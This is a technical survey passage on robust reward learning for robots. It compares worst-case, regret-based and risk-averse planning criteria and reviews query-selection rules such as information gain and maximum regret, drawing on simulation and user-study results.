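Regan and Boutilier tested the two criteria with a simulated user who gradually revealed the rewards by answering bound queries. A bound query asks whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b. The method sets b at the midpoint of the reward's remaining range, so either answer halves the range. A user who can't put a number on a reward can compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble.

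Regan and Boutilier tested two ways of choosing which reward to ask about, each combined with minimax regret and with maximin. One chose the reward with the widest remaining interval. The other multiplied each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the opponent's policy, used that state and action, so it ignored rewards that hardly affected either policy.

The first test used 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, which gave 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret and the weighted questions, the robot found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 answers on average. It could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. The minimax-regret policies also had much lower true regret (the loss under the user's actual rewards) than the maximin policies.

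The weighted questions left most of the uncertainty in place. When regret reached zero, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval each time reduced that figure to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

Except in the early rounds, minimax regret with weighted questions achieved a higher guaranteed utility than maximin, even though maximin maximises guaranteed utility. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions. The result therefore shows that regret is good at directing questions. Given the same information, a minimax-regret policy can't guarantee more utility than a maximin policy, which by definition has the highest guaranteed utility available.

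The second test involved sharing three units of computing resources between two servers, a problem with 90 states and ten actions, and therefore 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The robot had asked about 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for maximin with the same weighting rule.

All the answers in the experiments were correct, and the comparison included no robot that maximised expected utility. Planning for the average reward would have been an obvious comparison in the random problems, where the true rewards were drawn uniformly from a fixed interval.

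### How much the feedback leaves open

The smallest achievable worst-case loss can also measure how useful a person's feedback is. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, a reward learning problem consists of feedback, which narrows the set of possible rewards, and an application, which specifies the learner's options and the loss from each option under each reward. The robust choice minimizes the worst-case loss over the remaining rewards, and that minimum is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application. For planning, the loss is regret, so uninformativeness is the minimax regret.

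In the example, the person's preference for A over V reduced uninformativeness from 1/2 to 1/4. The same answer helps less at the site where the robot must spend at least as much time in the neutral state as in state 1. There, uninformativeness falls only from 1/3 to 1/4.

An earlier framework by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tests only whether the same choice is best under all the consistent rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show the limits of this test with three actions that are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one hypothesis, and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under the other. The best action differs between the hypotheses, but if Δ is small, always taking the first action is nearly optimal under both, with a regret of at most Δ. They wrongly suggest that taking the first two actions equally often would be better still. With Δ = 0.1, this equal mixture has a regret of 1/2 under the first hypothesis, whereas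 the minimax choice takes the first action about 91% of the time and limits regret to about 0.09.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves a much narrower problem than planning. It estimates how strongly a person prefers one given policy to another, as in the simulation with Alice on the three-lane road. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value, M and m, that are consistent with the person's demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories and policies. Its estimate is the midpoint of M and m, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. For A against B in the running example, the estimate is 1/3 and the maximum error is 2/3.

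Rob-ReL can work from recorded runs without knowing the policies exactly. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of a run. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies all the feedback by a margin, and the algorithm needs more data when that margin is smaller. The bound on the number of recorded runs grows with the fifth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32. The simulation with Alice used the exact policies and dynamics, so it didn't test these guarantees.

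Rob-ReL doesn't choose a policy, but its output is enough to choose between two. If the midpoint is positive, the first policy has the smaller maximum regret. For a short list of policies, a robot could compute M for every ordered pair and find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It could not do this for every policy it might follow, and the result would not account for mixtures of policies.

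### A worst case over likely hypotheses

These methods assume that the feedback rules out some hypotheses, but under the fixed-rate and Bradley–Terry models, no answer rules any out. A robot that guarded against every value of a from 0 to 1 would pick x = 1/2 under both criteria, no matter how often the person chose A over B. A worst-case robot that expects the person to make mistakes therefore needs a way to leave out hypotheses that are possible but unlikely.

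Hadfield-Menell and colleagues guard against the worst case by sampling. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward function that a designer wrote for a training environment as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function that produces good behaviour in that environment. If the environment contained no lava, a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so both remain plausible. The robot samples reward weights from the resulting posterior and chooses the policy whose lowest utility across the sample is highest.

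The sample size affects how cautious this robot is, though the paper doesn't treat it as a measure of caution. A hypothesis with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten samples and a 99% chance among 500.

The robot can plan for the least favourable weights over the whole run or separately at each time step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise version substantially more robust in their tests. They suggest that one sampled weight vector is unlikely to contain the worst value for every type of terrain at once. But the stepwise version doesn't account for the benefit of hedging. In the running example, the robot values state 1 at 1/3 and state 2 at 0, their lowest weights. It therefore values H at 1/6 instead of its guaranteed 1/2, and picks A.

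The researchers compared three baselines for the reference point: the starting state, the average features of the training runs, and an average over all possible trajectories. The training-run average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test environments.

The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it. The results were similar when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no feature for lava. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

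The experiment recorded only whether the robot touched lava, so it couldn't show how much reward the robot lost by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the same caution would make their robot avoid a giant pot of gold. The experiment also didn't include a robot that maximised expected reward under the same posterior, so it doesn't separate the benefit of better inference from that of caution.

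Not all later work uses risk-averse planning. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, plans for the posterior mean and mentions risk-averse planning as an alternative. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) returns to risk-averse planning and lists three ways to do it: using the worst case per state, using the worst case per trajectory, and comparing with baseline features.

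### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make the degree of caution explicit. Their method, BROIL, uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. With α = 0.95, the CVaR of a policy is its average utility over the worst 5% of hypotheses. The robot chooses the policy that maximises

λ · (expected utility) + (1 − λ) · CVaR.

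At λ = 1 this is expected utility, and at λ = 0 the robot considers only the worst cases. For a finite sample of hypotheses, the whole problem is a linear program, because

CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(σ − U, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where U is the policy's utility under a randomly drawn hypothesis and σ acts as the threshold below which outcomes count as bad. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. The simpler value at risk uses only the threshold itself. It ignores how bad the outcomes below it are, and finding the policy that maximises it is NP-hard.

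In the running example, with all values of a equally likely and α = 0.95, the robot chooses H if λ is below about 0.47 and A if λ is above it. It can choose x = 3/4 only at the switching point, where there is a tie. A gradual change in λ can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

In the first of two case studies, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, without knowing the exact costs of replacing them or of doing nothing. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. The policy with the highest expected utility never replaced anything, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest of four machine states, and sometimes replaced them in the two states before it. Policies that optimized a mixture of the two objectives had slightly lower expected utility but did much better in the worst cases.

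In the second study, the demonstration crossed white cells and avoided red ones, but revealed little about how bad red was. One version of BROIL measured a policy's utility directly, and the other measured its advantage over the demonstrator. At λ = 0, where both versions are fully cautious, the first took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be bad too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. The second avoided red altogether because the demonstrator had never entered it.

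Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beat an earlier maximin method and a risk-neutral one, in expected utility and in the worst cases. BROIL had an advantage because they scored every method on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, while the other two methods had been designed for other objectives. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the approach to continuous states and actions, where the linear program no longer applies.

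BROIL needs a probability distribution, whereas the main attraction of the strict worst case is that it doesn't need one. Like maximin, BROIL's direct version also depends on the zero point. The baseline version avoids this because constants cancel, but it tends to stay close to the baseline. In the running example, it picks A at every λ when A is the baseline.

### Whether the worst case is too cautious

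Brown and colleagues object that worst-case planning treats the world as an opponent. A vacuum cleaner would not cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava, and an overly cautious car might never join a busy motorway. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli also say that worst-case methods may be too conservative, and they prefer an average. They add that the usual limits on the rewards may introduce a bias that nobody has examined. Their two papers, both from 2025, thus take opposite sides, depending on whether the designer can defend some measure over the rewards.

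The example supports the objection. If the designer knew from other users that a is almost always above 0.9, expected utility would favour A even more strongly. Maximin would still pick H and minimax regret would still pick x = 3/4, because they do not depend on how likely each value of a is, and a = 1/3 would remain possible.

Regan and Boutilier reply that the objection applies mainly to maximin, and Lutz and colleagues also describe regret as less conservative. This is true in the example, but regret is not simply a milder form of caution. Suppose a robot earns 1/2 where it is and could spend time in an unknown state worth anything from −1 to 1. A robot using maximin stays away, and so does one maximizing expected utility if all values are equally likely. A robot using minimax regret spends a quarter of its time there, because missing gold counts as regret just as touching lava does. Its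 largest regret is then 3/8, whether the state is worth 1 or −1. For a robot that lava could destroy, this would be a poor choice unless the designer's limits allowed for a loss much larger than any possible gain.

Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car that detects a strange object on the road should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner that encounters a new floor pattern faces little risk. This is a good reason to have a setting like λ, but the person's comparisons give no information about where to set it.

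The robot also loses less by being cautious if it doesn't have to commit to one policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be essential, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed their method in that direction. Lutz and colleagues study a case where the uncertainty disappears just before the robot acts, but someone has to prepare and approve its policies in advance. Across their test problems, going from one prepared policy to two produced the largest drop in regret, often to nearly zero. In the running example, a robot with both A and B ready would have no regret if it could find out in time which one the person prefers.

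## How the criteria compare when robots choose what to show

A person will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot needs a rule for choosing which two behaviours to compare next. EUS is one such rule, but much of the robotics research uses others. These rules differ in what the next answer should reduce: the volume of the version space, the uncertainty about the weights, the number of behaviours that might still be best, or the loss from performing the wrong behaviour.

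### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal for robots in 2017. The robot multiplies the posterior probability of each weight vector by the chance of a given answer under that vector. If it doesn't rescale the result, the total falls from 1 to P(q), the overall probability of answer q. The answer has then removed 1 − P(q). Averaging over the possible answers gives

expected volume removed = 1 − Σ P(q)².

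For two options this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks the first. It is highest, at 1/2, when the robot considers both answers equally likely.

However, a robot also can't predict a person's answer if it shows her the same behaviour twice. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that a question with identical options always gets the maximum volume removal score, although the answer reveals nothing. Nearly identical options score close to the maximum if people make more mistakes when the options are closer in utility. The paper acknowledges that volume removal had worked in practice, but its examples include pairs that a person could hardly tell apart.

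Choosing one question at a time by this rule comes with a guarantee about the total volume removed. But that volume is measured on the posterior before rescaling, and a question with identical options also removes half of it.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues introduced information gain as a remedy in 2019. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The score of a question is

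I = H(q) − E[H(q | w)].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about her answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, averaged over the posterior, and it is high when she would find the options hard to tell apart. With identical options, both terms are one bit and the score is zero. The robot therefore looks for questions that she can answer confidently but whose answers it can't predict.

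If the person never errs, the second term is zero, and the two rules rank all pairs in the same order. Both scores then depend only on p and peak at 1/2. They come apart when her answers contain errors. In the running example, suppose *a* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1, and the person makes logistic errors with γ = 5. The robot could ask about these pairs:

| Pair shown | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Value of the answer for the next decision |
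|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.008 |
| A and H | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |
| B and G | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| A and A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the expected value of information. Only the comparison of A with B can change what the robot does, and volume removal ranks it last. Information gain ranks it first because A and B differ more in utility than the other pairs, so her answer is more reliable.

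Information gain would not have selected this pair if her answers were free of errors. Asking her to compare B and G would yield a full bit because it splits the range in half, while comparing A and B would yield only 0.81 bits. Yet the robot would perform A whatever she said about B and G. The rule's main weakness is that it measures how much the robot learns about the weights, whether or not the robot needs that information.

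*Improving through Interaction* (March 2026) raises a related objection. It holds that the robot's suggestions should get visibly better as the person answers. The first term of information gain is highest when the options have equal utility under the robot's best estimate, however good or bad they are. The paper argues that choosing options by information gain therefore prioritizes uncertainty over quality and behaves badly near convergence.

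Information gain also lacks volume removal's guarantee for choosing one question at a time, but it provides a stopping rule. If the designer assigns each question a cost c(Q), the robot asks the question with the highest I − c(Q) and stops when that value is negative for every question. The designer has to express the cost in bits, which don't convert into utility at a fixed rate. For example, showing B and G would yield 0.26 bits but no utility.

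### Rules that look at the resulting behaviour

Equivalence-region removal, the rule in Wilde and colleagues' 2019 work, starts from the behaviours that could still be best. The robot tries to reject as much of the probability on equivalence regions as it can. When answers contain no errors, we can write the score of a pair as

Σ P(q) × (probability of the regions that answer q rules out entirely).

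In the example, A's region has probability 3/4 and B's has 1/4. Comparing A with B always eliminates one of the two regions, so the score is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. Comparing B with G scores only 1/8. If she prefers G, her answer eliminates B's region, but if she prefers B, it removes only part of A's region and leaves all of B's.

Wilde and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that this rule can be slow. In some problems, every available question affects only a few regions, so the robot has to ask many questions.

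Their replacement, maximum regret, looks for two behaviours that would be costly to confuse. Let P be the best path under weights w_P and Q the best path under w_Q. The regret of P under w_Q is the ratio

r(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c*(w_Q),

where c(P, w_Q) is what P costs a person with weights w_Q and c*(w_Q) is the lowest cost she could have had. Either path might turn out to be the wrong one, so the robot adds the regrets in both directions. This symmetric regret is

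r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P).

If the person never errs, the robot searches for the pair of weight vectors in the version space with the highest symmetric regret, and shows her the two paths. If she can make mistakes, no weight vector is impossible, and the largest regret might involve preferences that she almost certainly doesn't have. The robot then weights the sum by the probability of both vectors given her answers:

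P(w_P | answers) × P(w_Q | answers) × [r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)].

For tasks with rewards instead of costs, the regret is one minus the ratio. In the running example, the worst confusion is between a = 1, where choosing B earns 0 instead of 1, and a = 1/3, where choosing A earns 1/3 instead of 2/3. The symmetric regret is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and the robot compares A with B. It never considers G, which isn't the best behaviour for anyone.

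The rule's exact search is a non-convex problem, so Wilde and colleagues search a finite sample of weight vectors. They also need a planner that can find the best path for each vector. Ellis and colleagues regard this as the main practical obstacle.

The score also doesn't depend on how many weight vectors favor each path. Suppose the person's answers had narrowed the range of a to between 0.49 and 1. She would prefer B to A in only 2% of that range, and if she answered without errors, asking would gain her 0.0002 on average, down from 0.042. But the symmetric regret would fall only from 1.5 to 1.04, because a single vector that favors B is enough to keep it high.

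In the version for costs, a path compared with itself scores 2, because both ratios are 1. This matters near the end of learning, when every weight vector that fits all the answers has the same best path. If the robot assumes that 85% of answers are correct, showing that path twice scores higher than comparing it with the best path of a vector that contradicts one answer, unless the two ratios in that comparison add up to more than about 11. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would remove the problem, and the version for rewards doesn't have it.

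An advantage of ratios is that the scale of the weights cancels. But the ratios depend on where zero lies, which a person's comparisons can't determine. Ellis and colleagues restate the rule with differences in reward, so the zero point cancels but the scale matters.

### Maximum regret against information gain

Wilde and colleagues tested maximum regret against information gain, using the implementation that Bıyık and colleagues had published. They simulated three tasks:

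- **Driver:** the three-lane road with a second vehicle and four features.
- **Extended Driver:** the same road with additional features, such as the distance travelled, the lowest speed and the strongest acceleration.
- **Mobile:** a robot crossing a site with 18 marked areas. Each area has a weight and so does travel time, which makes 19.

In each trial, the robot asked ten questions and then planned for the posterior mean of the weights. The researchers repeated the driving experiments 200 times, drawing each simulated user's weights at random. This produced some odd preferences, such as a dislike of following the road. The users' errors followed a logistic model, but the maximum-regret robot wrongly assumed a fixed accuracy of 85%.

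On the driving tasks, the robot chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths when using information gain, and from the 40,000 pairs that 200 optimal paths can form when using maximum regret. Using the optimal paths for information gain as well made no difference on these tasks. On Mobile, information gain did very poorly with random paths, so the researchers used the same set of optimal paths for both rules.

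| Task | Weight error | Path error | Average chance of a correct answer (information gain / maximum regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lower with information gain | About equal overall | 0.84 / 0.94 |
| Extended Driver | Little progress with either rule | Lower with maximum regret from the fourth question | 0.92 / 0.96 |
| Mobile | Equally poor | Much lower with maximum regret | 0.99 / 0.99 |

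On Driver, maximum regret did better between the second and eighth questions, and information gain did slightly better in the last two. On Extended Driver, information gain started better but made little progress after the sixth question. Its median path error was still about 0.05 at the end, which means the path was about 5% worse than the best one. With maximum regret, the mean and median errors were close to zero by the eighth question.

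The difference was largest on Mobile. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, although a few failures kept the mean error at about 0.05. Information gain reached a median error of zero only at the eighth question, when its mean error was still about 0.15.

Information gain also produced harder questions than maximum regret in both driving tasks, although its designers wanted easy questions. Maximum regret has no term for the person's uncertainty, but it selects pairs of paths that would be a serious mistake to confuse. Those paths differ a lot in cost, which makes them easy to tell apart.

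### How the score changes the ranking

Information gain has lower weight error than maximum regret on Driver, and the two rules have about the same weight error on the other two tasks. They tie on path error on Driver, but maximum regret has clearly lower path error on the others. Each rule does best on the measure closest to what it tries to reduce. Path error is closer to what the person experiences, at least on the task the robot trained for.

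It is less clear whether the advantage carries over to new tasks. Path errors in old and new driving scenarios were strongly correlated, but the experiment used randomly generated weight estimates rather than robots that had learned with either rule. It therefore supports path error as a measure but doesn't show that maximum regret transfers better. Weight error was informative only below 0.01, where the robot found the best path in every new scenario. Above that, the results varied widely.

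Ellis and colleagues let the designer build the measure into the rule. The designer supplies a function f that scores how well two reward functions agree, and the robot maximises

E[ f(R_w, R_w′) ],

where w and w′ are two independent draws from the posterior after the person's answer, and the average also covers her possible answers. Once all the plausible reward functions agree on what f measures, the robot has nothing left to gain by asking. To avoid sampling a new posterior for every possible question and answer, the robot reweights draws from the current one.

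Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w. If f instead penalises the loss from acting on one hypothesis when the other is true, the best question in the running example is A against B. After either answer (again assuming no errors), the same behaviour is best for all remaining values of a, so the loss is zero. After B against G, the best behaviour can still depend on a.

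The function f can also apply to a different environment from the one where the robot asks its questions. For example, a person can judge simulated runs while f measures agreement on a real robot's runs. Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. They report improvements of up to 85% over the state of the art in learning rewards that transfer to new domains.

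### What researchers use in 2026

Despite these results, information gain remains the usual choice when the reward has few unknown weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls it the state of the art for such problems. *CRED* (2026) lists maximum regret among the alternatives but uses information gain because it directly measures the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) keeps the informational approach and adds a new model of how confident people are in their answers. It constructs questions from a continuous range of options, and one of its tests tuned the controller of a simulated mobile robot.

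For neural networks, computing a full posterior takes a lot of computation, so the most common rule is ensemble disagreement. The robot trains several networks and asks the person about the pair of behaviours on which their predictions vary most. If a share p of the networks predicts that the person will prefer the first option, the variance is p(1 − p), which is half the volume-removal score for error-free answers. Each network predicts only which option is preferred, not by how much, so the networks can split evenly over two behaviours that are almost equally good.

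### Tuning robots that walk

Experiments on walking robots have used a different rule, Thompson sampling. The robot draws one utility function at random from its posterior and shows the behaviour that is best under it. In the running example, it would show A three times out of four and B otherwise. If the person had just seen A, the robot would often show it again and learn nothing new. But it would spend most of its time on behaviours that are likely to be good, which matters when each demonstration uses real hardware.

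In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences*, Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used Thompson sampling to set the controller gains on two robots. A gain determines how strongly the controller corrects an error, and a poor combination can make the robot shake or fall. There is no agreed measure of good walking, so an operator watched each combination for about a minute, said whether it was better or worse than the previous one, and labelled it "very bad", "neutral" or "very good". The researchers modelled utility as a Gaussian process over combinations of gains.

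| Robot | Gains tuned | Possible combinations | Trials | Time | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, which walks in a plane | 6 | 8,000 | 50 | 1 hour | One session |
| Cassie, which walks freely | 12 | About 69 billion | 100 per session | 2 hours per session | One expert and one novice |

None of the first settings let AMBER walk without help. By the end, the robot had tried three settings that the operator rated "very good", and these produced stable walking. At first, Cassie's motors chattered and the robot wandered so much that the operator had to keep steering it back. Its walking improved noticeably in both sessions.

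The experiments show that the whole procedure can work on real machines, even with a novice. But they don't show how much Thompson sampling contributed, because the researchers didn't test another query rule or manual tuning on either robot. The researchers also stopped once the robot had tried satisfactory settings, so the number of trials doesn't measure how many the method generally needs.

Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) compared Thompson sampling with information gain and random choice in simulations for *POLAR*, a software toolbox. They describe Thompson sampling as minimising regret, which here means the total shortfall of all the behaviours the robot tries, unlike Wilde and colleagues' regret. A robot that minimises this total avoids showing bad behaviours. Their version of information gain considers only behaviours whose utility could plausibly exceed a threshold. This limit makes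 sense for an exoskeleton, because the person answering the questions is also wearing the robot.

In the simulation, Thompson sampling concentrated on the best behaviours, while information gain spread its choices more evenly but still avoided the worst. The researchers then tested how different kinds of feedback affect each rule. They scored Thompson sampling by its error in finding the best behaviour, and information gain by its error in predicting the person's labels. They also used different test functions for the two rules, so the results don't show which is better. *APReL* (2021), another toolbox, includes volume removal, disagreement, information gain, maximum regret and Thompson sampling, which should make direct comparisons easier.

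### Questions about what the teaching missed

The newest work changes what the robot believes before it asks its first question. A robot often starts from demonstrations, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that, when the robot chooses questions by information gain, asking them after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. But demonstrations can mislead the robot. For example, someone showing it how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. The robot then wastes its first questions correcting a false belief.

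Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this with an "informed prior". An earlier method of theirs sorts the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what matters for the task. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well. For features she neglected, it discards its estimate and treats every weight as equally plausible. It assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. The robot still chooses questions by information gain, but they now mostly concern the neglected features, because most of its uncertainty is about those. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

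The researchers simulated an arm with seven joints in two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractions. The robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. They scored each method by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that ranked highest under the posterior mean. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the informed prior beat standard information gain by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting.

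One baseline kept the misleading belief but changed the query rule to measure information only about the neglected features. In these tests, the informed prior, which corrected the belief, learned faster than this baseline as well.

In a user study, 12 people each answered 80 questions, ten for each combination of two tasks and four conditions. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts, and combining them worked best. Explanations also reduced the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But participants did not significantly prefer any condition, and some disliked having to judge by a single feature.

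The study was more controlled than ordinary teaching. The researchers told participants what the robot should care about, simulated the demonstrations, and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when that list is wrong. In the simulations, wrongly classifying a well-taught feature as neglected initially set the robot back.

In the simulations, adding explanations to the standard method lowered its eventual performance, because the simulated person's answers no longer gave information about the other features. In the study with real people, explanations helped. The results may differ because real people, unlike the simulated person, can't weigh all the features at once without an explanation.

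After ten questions in a simulated kitchen, the researchers also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through the actual kitchen. When the demonstrations did not account for the cat, the arm carried the knife substantially closer to it under the standard method than under the informed prior. The two methods produced similar behavior when the demonstrations did not account for the direction of the blade.

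### What the robot performs in the end

A robot can use one rule to choose its questions and another to choose its final behaviour. Wilde and colleagues' robot asks about the largest regret, but then plans for the posterior mean instead of minimising its maximum regret. Merker and colleagues rank a bank of existing trajectories by the posterior mean, and the arm in the kitchen carried out the top ones. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues chose the gains with the highest estimated utility among those the robot had already tried. In both Cassie sessions, these gains also produced the walking the operator had liked most.

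All three choices maximise expected utility, but over different sets of behaviours. Restricting the choice to behaviours the robot has already tried can give the person a worse result. If she had seen A, V and H and preferred H, the robot would perform H, although B would be better on average. The restriction may still be reasonable for a walking robot, because an untested combination of gains could make it fall.

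### Which rules have met in the same test

| Rules compared | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain and volume removal | Earlier studies that Ellis and colleagues cite | Information gain recovers the weights and predicts answers better |
| Maximum regret and information gain | Three simulated tasks, ten questions each | Depends on the score; maximum regret finds better paths on the two larger tasks |
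| Ellis and colleagues' rule and information gain | Synthetic, assistive-robot and language tasks | Their rule learns rewards that transfer better |
| Thompson sampling and information gain within a threshold | Simulation by Tucker and colleagues | Different choices of behaviour, with no common score |
| Information gain with and without the informed prior | Simulation and 12 people | The informed prior learns faster |

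These results can't be combined into one ranking. Information gain beat volume removal mainly on measures of the weights and of predicted answers, while maximum regret beat information gain on measures of the paths. In their 2020 paper, Wilde and colleagues criticised volume removal and their own earlier rule, equivalence-region removal, but included neither in their experiments. They left a user study of maximum regret to future work.

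Wilde, Tucker and Merker and their colleagues did not test EUS or AEUS in their experiments, and APRIL's own tests came before most of these rules had been proposed for robots. Each walking experiment used one query rule, and the user study with 12 people varied the prior and the explanations but always used information gain. It is therefore still unknown which of maximum regret, information gain and EUS would give a real person the best robot after the same number of answers.
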